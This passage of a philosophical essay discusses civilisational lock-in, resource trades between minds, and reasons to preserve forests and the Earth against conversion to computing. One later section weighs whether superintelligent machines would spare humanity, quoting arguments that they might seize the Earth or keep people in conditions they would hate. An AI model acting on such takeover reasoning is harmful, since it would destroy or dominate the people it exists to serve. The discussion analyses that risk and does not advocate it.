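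Lock-in can still happen without a singleton. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) lists the settlement of space, along with AI-enforced institutions and concentrated power, among the events that could have extremely lasting effects. If many independent groups leave in different directions, they may never be able to agree on anything again, which would make their division as permanent as a world government could be.

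Not every kind of lock-in is harmful. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the risks of lock-in, uses "lock-in" for long-lasting features that are typically bad, but Finnveden and his co-authors mention basic human rights as something people might want to make permanent. They also suggest an institution that resists every source of change except those its founders endorse, such as voting or moral reflection.

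Elections would need new rules in a software society, because a voter could multiply its votes by copying itself. The authority would have to license copying or give one vote to each lineage, and whoever wrote those rules could largely decide the outcome.

Bostrom suggests that a good singleton could keep a variety of societies within it. Some regions could spend their fuel early while others waited, so each could learn from the results. This would restore some of the benefit of having neighbours, but no region could try living without the singleton's basic rules. The authority could also leave territory unassigned until its citizens knew more. A civilisation that planned to wait anyway would lose little by this, as long as it could trust whoever guarded the territory.

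### A trade between sunlight and cold matter

Different preferences can make it easier to share resources. Suppose a singleton contains two minds with equal claims to 100 stars like the Sun. One wants to use their light now, and the other wants matter that it can turn into energy when the universe is colder.

Suppose two minds are dividing 100 stars, and one wants to use the starlight now while the other wants to use the matter much later. If each takes 50 stars, the late mind's stars shine for billions of years with nobody using the light, and the early mind ends up with burnt-out stars it has no use for. Both would do better if the early mind caught the light of all 100 stars and the late mind got the matter afterwards. According to Sandberg and colleagues, a star radiates only about 0.07 per cent of its mass in its lifetime, so using the light would still leave nearly all the matter for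 the late mind.

| Arrangement | Early mind gets | Late mind gets |
|---|---|---|
| Each owns 50 stars | Light of 50 stars | Matter of about 50 stars |
| One uses the light, the other the matter | Light of 100 stars | Matter of about 99.9 stars |

This works only if the late mind can convert any kind of matter into energy. If it has to rely on hydrogen fusion, it would want to put the stars out, because they are burning its fuel. Sandberg and colleagues cite an estimate that hydrogen will make up only 20 per cent of ordinary matter after a trillion years, compared with around 70 per cent now.

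The two minds could still trade if their territory included the gas around the stars. By Sandberg and colleagues' estimates, gas in and between the galaxies of a supercluster outweighs the stars about 17 to 1. The late mind could take all the gas, about 95 per cent of the ordinary matter, and leave the stars to the early mind. However, most of this gas is thin and would be hard to collect.

The early mind receives its share first, and by the time its stars burn out, it may have found a use for the matter it promised to give up. A singleton could enforce the bargain, whereas two independent powers would have to guard against betrayal for billions of years.

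Some disagreements cannot be settled by trade. If one mind wants to run simulations full of suffering and another wants no such simulations to exist, any number that satisfies the first mind harms the second. The authority then has to take a side or impose a compromise that one of them regards as terrible.

### A singleton of living people

A world republic of living people could do most of the same things, such as assigning territory before settlement, taxing ruthless competitors, leaving machines to guard its fuel and enforcing trades between groups that wanted different resources. The early mind in the example could just as well be a human population that needs sunlight for its crops.

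Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, says that whether our descendants use up their surroundings or conserve them depends on how strongly they coordinate. He observes that in nature, genes cooperate within a body and animals within a tribe, but larger groups compete. Software minds without a common authority would be in the same position. A civilisation's ability to hold back from a race for resources therefore comes from unity, and being software matters mainly because it may make unity easier to achieve and keep.

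Even that advantage does not require the citizens to be software. The institutions that Finnveden and his co-authors describe could have AI officials and serve a human population. Generational turnover would still make a reserve harder to keep, but it would also give each generation a chance to correct an earlier mistake. A republic of humans or of software would lose that chance if it allowed its machines to overrule later voters.

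## What would be preserved

The argument's fifth premise is that a record or a simulation can stand in for the original. A civilisation that accepts this could scan a forest, put the land to another use and believe it had lost nothing. Whether it would be right depends on what it wanted to keep, which might be matter and negentropy for later use, information about the forest, or the forest itself.

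### Losses of matter and energy

A civilisation that saves its resources has to decide which natural losses are worth stopping. Sandberg and colleagues examine several, partly because any large effort to stop one should be visible from Earth.

Starlight is the most obvious loss, but it carries away only about 0.07 per cent of a star's mass, so a civilisation that can turn any matter into energy has little reason to put stars out. Stars also turn hydrogen into heavier elements, which may be more useful for building computers.

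Black holes take more, about 2.5 per cent of the matter that goes into new stars. To prevent this, a civilisation would have to stop stars of more than 25 solar masses from forming. It could do so by adding dust, which would make gas clouds cool quickly and break into smaller pieces. A galaxy that turns one solar mass of gas into stars each year would need roughly three Earth masses of dust a year, and its stars already make about 250 times that amount of heavy elements. Astronomers would notice a shortage of bright blue stars.

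Galaxies also lose gas to winds, though a large galaxy's gravity probably holds back all but 4 per cent of it. Sandberg and colleagues consider wrapping the Milky Way in a balloon of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. The balloon would weigh as much as 1.8 million Suns, and making it would require mining 400 million solar masses of stars or gas for carbon. They doubt it is worth building, because it would save only about ten times its own weight in gas.

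Collisions between galaxies throw stars, gas and dark matter into intergalactic space. To avoid one, a civilisation would have to change its galaxy's speed by 200 to 300 kilometres a second by throwing some mass the other way. Sandberg and colleagues say that this would use up at least 3.5 per cent of the galaxy's total mass, even if the exhaust were pure light. More than 95 per cent of a galaxy is dark matter, so they conclude that if only ordinary matter can serve as fuel, the manoeuvre would consume practically all of it.

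The paper's own formula gives a much lower figure. The fraction of mass lost is 1 − e^(−Δv/vₑ), where Δv is the change in speed and vₑ the speed of the exhaust. For a change of 300 kilometres a second and an exhaust of light, that is 0.1 per cent of the total mass, or at least 2 per cent of the ordinary matter. Whether the manoeuvre is worth losing that 2 per cent depends on how much matter the collision would throw out, which the paper doesn't give. A slower exhaust would still rule the manoeuvre out. Ejecting stars at 1,000 kilometres a second, the paper's other method, would use up 18 to 26 per cent of the total mass, far more than all the ordinary matter.

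The right policy therefore depends on what the civilisation is short of.

| Loss | If ordinary matter is scarce | If total mass-energy is scarce |
|---|---|---|
| Starlight | Small, and the stars make useful elements | Small |
| Black holes | 2.5 per cent of the matter that forms stars, permanently | Small, if the civilisation can extract energy from black holes |
| Galaxy collisions | Avoiding one uses ordinary matter to move dark matter as well | Avoiding one saves dark matter that may be worth more than the fuel |

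The expansion of the universe causes by far the largest loss because it carries most matter permanently out of reach. Colonists could travel outwards and send matter home. Sandberg and colleagues calculate that this could bring in about 2,700 times the mass of the home supercluster, or only 7.7 per cent of the mass within reach. If diffuse gas and dark matter cannot power the journey, the yield falls about a hundredfold. Such a project would convert large parts of galaxies into radiation, and astronomers have not observed anything similar.

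Bennett and colleagues also speculate that a civilisation able to make dark matter could store mass in that form until it needed the mass. Dark matter barely interacts with anything, so its entropy hardly rises.

All of this applies equally to a biological civilisation with good machines. A human state would also let the stars shine if it could turn matter into energy, and would otherwise count the hydrogen they burn as a loss.

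### How much of a forest fits in a record

A perfect record of a forest, one that specified the position and motion of every molecule, would be larger than the forest. Entropy measures how much information such a record needs. For liquid water at room temperature, that is about 12 bits per molecule, or 4 bits per atom, so even a memory that stored one bit in every atom would need about four times as many atoms as the water it described.

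Nobody would want most of that information, because it describes the random motion of molecules. Rolston (1986) estimates in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* that a handful of rich soil may hold ten billion organisms and trillions of bits of biological information. At one bit per atom, a record of a few trillion bits would weigh less than a billionth of a gram. A useful record can therefore be tiny, but only if someone chooses what to leave out.

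That decision requires knowing what will matter later. Rolston points out that biologists are bad at predicting what they will find. Nobody suspected that a periwinkle from Madagascar contained vincristine, now a cancer drug, until someone examined the plant. A survey that recorded only the shapes and positions of the leaves would have missed it. A civilisation that doesn't yet know which details it will need would use fewer resources by keeping a forest than by making any other complete record of it.

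A simulated forest can go on developing after the real one has gone, but small differences between the two at the start would soon lead it to a different future. It might produce interesting new species, though they wouldn't be the ones the real forest would have produced.

These problems matter less to a civilisation that values the forest only for particular information, such as the genomes of its trees. They also leave open whether a good enough copy would replace the forest for someone who valued it for its own sake.

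### Cohen's defence of existing things

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen thought that replacing something valuable can be a loss even when the replacement is better. In *Rescuing conservatism*, Cohen (2011) defends a bias towards keeping what is valuable, though a sufficiently large improvement can outweigh it.

Cohen gives three grounds for preserving existing things of value. People value a particular thing as well as the amount of value in it, as when someone loves a painting and not just its beauty. They also value things because of a personal connection. Finally, some things ought to be accepted as given. Quigley (2024) reports in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that Cohen found an attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant. A civilisation that planned to turn all matter into computronium would clearly have that attitude.

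Someone who cares only about total value has no such bias. On that view, a forest should be replaced as soon as its matter could do more good in another form, and a record of it is just a small bonus. Someone who thinks that only experiences count would see no loss if a simulation gave all the forest's visitors and animals equally good experiences.

Defenders of total value can partly accommodate Cohen's view. They can count a thing's history as part of its value, as *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains, so an ancient forest would be worth more than a perfect copy made yesterday. The same paper treats it as intuitive that reasons to preserve historic things are stronger than the amount of value in them would suggest, which would leave something for Cohen's view to explain.

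*Conservatism Reconsidered* (2021) offers a way to isolate that remainder by comparing two histories. In one, a valuable thing has always existed and is destroyed at a certain moment. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts for ever. Both histories contain the same thing for the same length of time, so anyone who prefers the second must object to destruction as such. Quigley accepts that some people have this preference but doubts that it is strong enough to explain most conservative feeling.

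Quigley's own explanation is that people grow attached to things that form part of their lives, and losing those things hurts. They would also be less happy if everything in their lives could always be replaced. This explanation has odd results for software minds. If an engineer could painlessly delete a mind's attachment to a forest, that mind would no longer have this reason to keep the forest. Quigley also holds that the reason to restore a lost thing fades gradually, but a mind that paused on the day the forest burned and woke a trillion years later would presumably miss it as much as it did that day.

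Quigley attributes another account to the philosopher Jacob Nebel, on which some things matter for their own sake and preserving them is good for them, regardless of anyone's feelings. Nebel thinks these may include ecosystems and works of art. If so, editing the citizens' attachments would not remove the reason to keep the forest.

None of these accounts favours living things over software as such. Citizens who had grown up in a simulated city could be as attached to it as villagers are to a wood. Cohen's bias would then give a computing civilisation a reason to keep old programs running when better ones were available. It might preserve as much as a biological polity does, though the things it preserved would be different.

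### Worlds without life

Rolston extends the case for preservation to places where nothing lives. He thinks nature builds things of "formed integrity", such as a planet with its own structure and history, and that people should respect them wherever they occur. He warns against calling uninhabitable places wastes, arguing that Mars is no more a failed Earth than a rock is a failed tree.

Rolston intends his rules to be weighed against other reasons, and they permit some exploitation of space. One rule protects any natural place distinctive enough to deserve a proper name, such as Jupiter's Great Red Spot. Another protects exotic extremes, which might include ice volcanoes on Saturn's moon Titan. A third protects places with an unusually rich history. Rolston would let engineers simulate a nuclear meltdown on the Moon's Mare Imbrium but not in the crater Tycho, which holds more evidence about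 the past. The remaining rules in *The Preservation of Natural Value in the Solar System* protect places with creative potential, aesthetic qualities or "transformative value".

A computing civilisation could follow these rules fairly easily as long as it stayed small. Most comets are probably too ordinary to qualify for protection. The full cold swarm described earlier would be harder to build within the rules, because its builders would have to take apart a giant planet. A biological civilisation might be more destructive on Mars, where it would want to change the air and melt the ice.

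Rolston's view depends on whether things can have value when no one is there to value them. In one essay, Rolston argues that other species flourish in their habitats whether or not humans experience any satisfaction. In another, Rolston considers whether tourists in Yosemite confer value on the sequoias by admiring their age and majesty. On that account, a lifeless planet that nobody ever thought about would have no value. But software minds could presumably admire sequoias too, so they could confer the same value on them as the tourists do.

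Humans also have a practical reason to protect the forest, because they depend on living things for food and air. Rolston, in *The Future of Environmental Ethics*, notes that people have always built their technology inside the biosphere, and that technology could in future replace it. A society of software minds would have made that change. It could still love forests, but it would not need them for food or air, so it could misjudge their value without endangering its own supply of either.

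### Whether computed minds feel anything

The case for replacing forests and people with software is much weaker if computed minds have no experiences. A simulated deer might behave exactly like a real one and feel nothing. If only experiences have value, a civilisation that replaced every living thing with such simulations would destroy everything of value, even though its records remained intact.

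Asking a program whether it is conscious would not settle the question, because an accurate copy of a person's behaviour would say the same things about being conscious as the person does, whether or not it felt anything. Some philosophers expect any system with the right organisation to have experiences. Others think that experience depends on something physical that a simulation represents but does not have, just as a simulated storm does not make the computer wet. If Tegmark is right that the information in a conscious system must form a whole, then whether the program is conscious would depend on how its hardware works.

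Living animals are more likely than software minds to have experiences, and a cautious civilisation might keep some for that reason. How cautious it needs to be depends on how it values large numbers of lives. At Bostrom's figure of 10²⁵ software minds per star, the share of sunlight that reaches the Earth could support about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ of them, over half a million for each person now alive. Someone who counts only human and software lives, and values them in proportion to their number, would give up the Earth for the software minds unless the chance that those minds had experiences was below about 1 in 560,000. Someone who mainly wants the universe to contain some happy lives would keep the Earth even if that chance were 99 per cent, because the Earth receives such a small part of the Sun's output.

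### The price of sparing the Earth

The Earth intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light. Giving that up for five billion years would equal giving up the Sun's whole output for a little over two years.

If a civilisation built a swarm of solar panels inside the Earth's orbit and left a hole for the Earth's usual sunlight, waste heat from the panels would still warm the planet by roughly 50 degrees. The swarm would give off all the energy it absorbed as heat, so the Earth would receive about as much energy from the panels as from the Sun. The builders would have to shade the Earth from the panels or point the panels' radiators elsewhere.

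A swarm at 10 kelvin would avoid this problem, because it would orbit far beyond Neptune. The Earth would keep both its sunlight and a cold sky, and the swarm could catch the Earth's heat. Each joule that came by way of the Earth would yield about 4 per cent less computing than a joule straight from the Sun, so sparing the planet would reduce the swarm's output by less than 2 parts in 100 billion.

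The price is far higher for a civilisation that is short of matter.

| Scarce resource | The Earth's share |
|---|---|
| Sunlight | 0.000000045 per cent |
| Mass of the Sun and planets | 0.0003 per cent |
| Mass of the planets | 0.2 per cent |
| Mass of the four rocky planets | 51 per cent |

The Earth, like an equal mass of comets, would make enough 12-kelvin panels to process about 0.7 per cent of the Sun's light, 16 million times as much as falls on the planet now. A civilisation that needed panels would therefore want the Earth's rock far more than the sunlight that falls on it. The temptation to use the rock would be greatest early on, when the only mines and factories were on the Earth.

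A civilisation that planned to wait 180 billion years before using its matter would lose even less by preserving the Earth, because it would not need the planet's rock for a very long time. The Sun is slowly brightening and will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life in roughly a billion years. The civilisation could leave the biosphere alone until it died out naturally, then take the rock before the dying Sun engulfed the planet.

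### Whether anyone would pay it

Yudkowsky argued in 2024, against people who thought otherwise, that the solar system's size is no reason to expect superintelligent machines to leave the Earth alone, even if they would give up very little by doing so. He compared the Earth's share of the Sun's light to $77 of the roughly $170 billion held by Bernard Arnault, a French businessman. A stranger still can't expect Arnault to hand over $77. On the same scale, the Earth's share of the planets' mass would be about $380 million.

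The argument is correct but incomplete. How few resources it would take to preserve the Earth matters only if someone wants the Earth to survive, or wants something its survival would provide. The estimate of 4.5 × 10¹⁵ software minds illustrates this. A civilisation that wanted as many minds as possible would think the Earth's sunlight was wasted on eight billion people, even though that sunlight would be a tiny part of its energy supply.

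The researcher Paul Christiano has suggested that machines might care slightly about the creatures that already exist. Slight concern could be enough if preserving them takes few resources. Suppose a civilisation devotes a trillionth of its resources to the Earth's inhabitants. If it had only one star, that share would provide less than a 400th of the sunlight the Earth receives. If it had 450 stars, the same share would provide all of that sunlight. If it had a whole galaxy, the share would provide many millions of times as much, so the dangerous period would be the early one, provided that the concern lasted.

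Wei Dai replied to Christiano that a mind with one faint humanlike preference might have others, such as enjoying power over the weak. It might then keep people alive in conditions they would hate. It might also care about humans in some distorted form and replace real ones with whatever suited it better. Slight concern makes survival more likely, but the survivors might not welcome it.

Others hope that machines would trade with humans. Economists have shown that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky objects that this result assumes both countries continue to exist, and doesn't show that the stronger one gains more by trading with the weaker than by taking its land. Humans could resist, but this would deter the machines only if they stood to lose more from the resistance than they would gain by taking the Earth.

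A civilisation might also spare the Earth to protect its reputation. If it later met an equal, a record of destroying its own creators could make it look like a bad partner. This reason weakens if the civilisation becomes a singleton and learns that it has no equals within reach, but it could still apply to rival powers.

Doubt about its own values would give a civilisation a reason to spare a biosphere even then. The hedging that Sandberg and colleagues recommend for colonisation plans would apply here too, because destroying a biosphere is hard to reverse, while a civilisation that spares one can still change its mind. But this reason applies only if the civilisation has such doubts and thinks living things might have value, so it would not apply to a machine certain that it wanted paperclips.

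A computing civilisation might also preserve the Earth out of curiosity. An undisturbed biosphere shows how life and intelligence develop, and a complete record of one would take more matter than the biosphere itself. But researchers may not need every detail, and they might lose interest in the rest of the biosphere once they had learned enough from samples and simulations. They could also preserve forests and microbes for scientific study without protecting human freedom.

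### What a biological polity might keep

Living people want the Earth without needing an argument for it. *On eating the sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats the Sun as a store of matter and energy and predicts that it will eventually be dismantled even if humans remain in power. One commenter thinks a roughly democratic government would probably refuse, because most people will want to live on the Earth in their physical bodies and many will want children. That seems a reasonable guess about present voters, but it is less reliable for their descendants after a million years of living elsewhere.

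Some proposals would protect much more than one planet. The astronomer Martin Elvis and the philosopher Tony Milligan have suggested that people should use no more than an eighth of the solar system and leave the rest as wilderness. Bennett and colleagues ask for far less. They hope that a powerful civilisation would use a small fraction of its resources to keep a few stars and supernovae as a "grand public art project". A computing or a biological civilisation could adopt either policy.

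Under the one-eighth limit, a computing civilisation could build a swarm at 300 kelvin, since the panels would have only about twice the mass of the dwarf planet Ceres. It could not build the full swarm at 12 kelvin from the planets, because that would take about 30 per cent of their mass. If the limit applied to each region separately, even the 300-kelvin swarm would exceed it in the asteroid belt, taking nearly 90 per cent of the material there.

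The limit also leaves time to stop. An economy whose use of materials doubles every 20 years would take 60 years to go from using one eighth of the solar system to using all of it. A software population that doubled every year would have only three years, if its builders could supply hardware that fast. To have the same 60 years, it would need to set its limit at about a billionth of a billionth of the planets' mass, or roughly 2 million tonnes.
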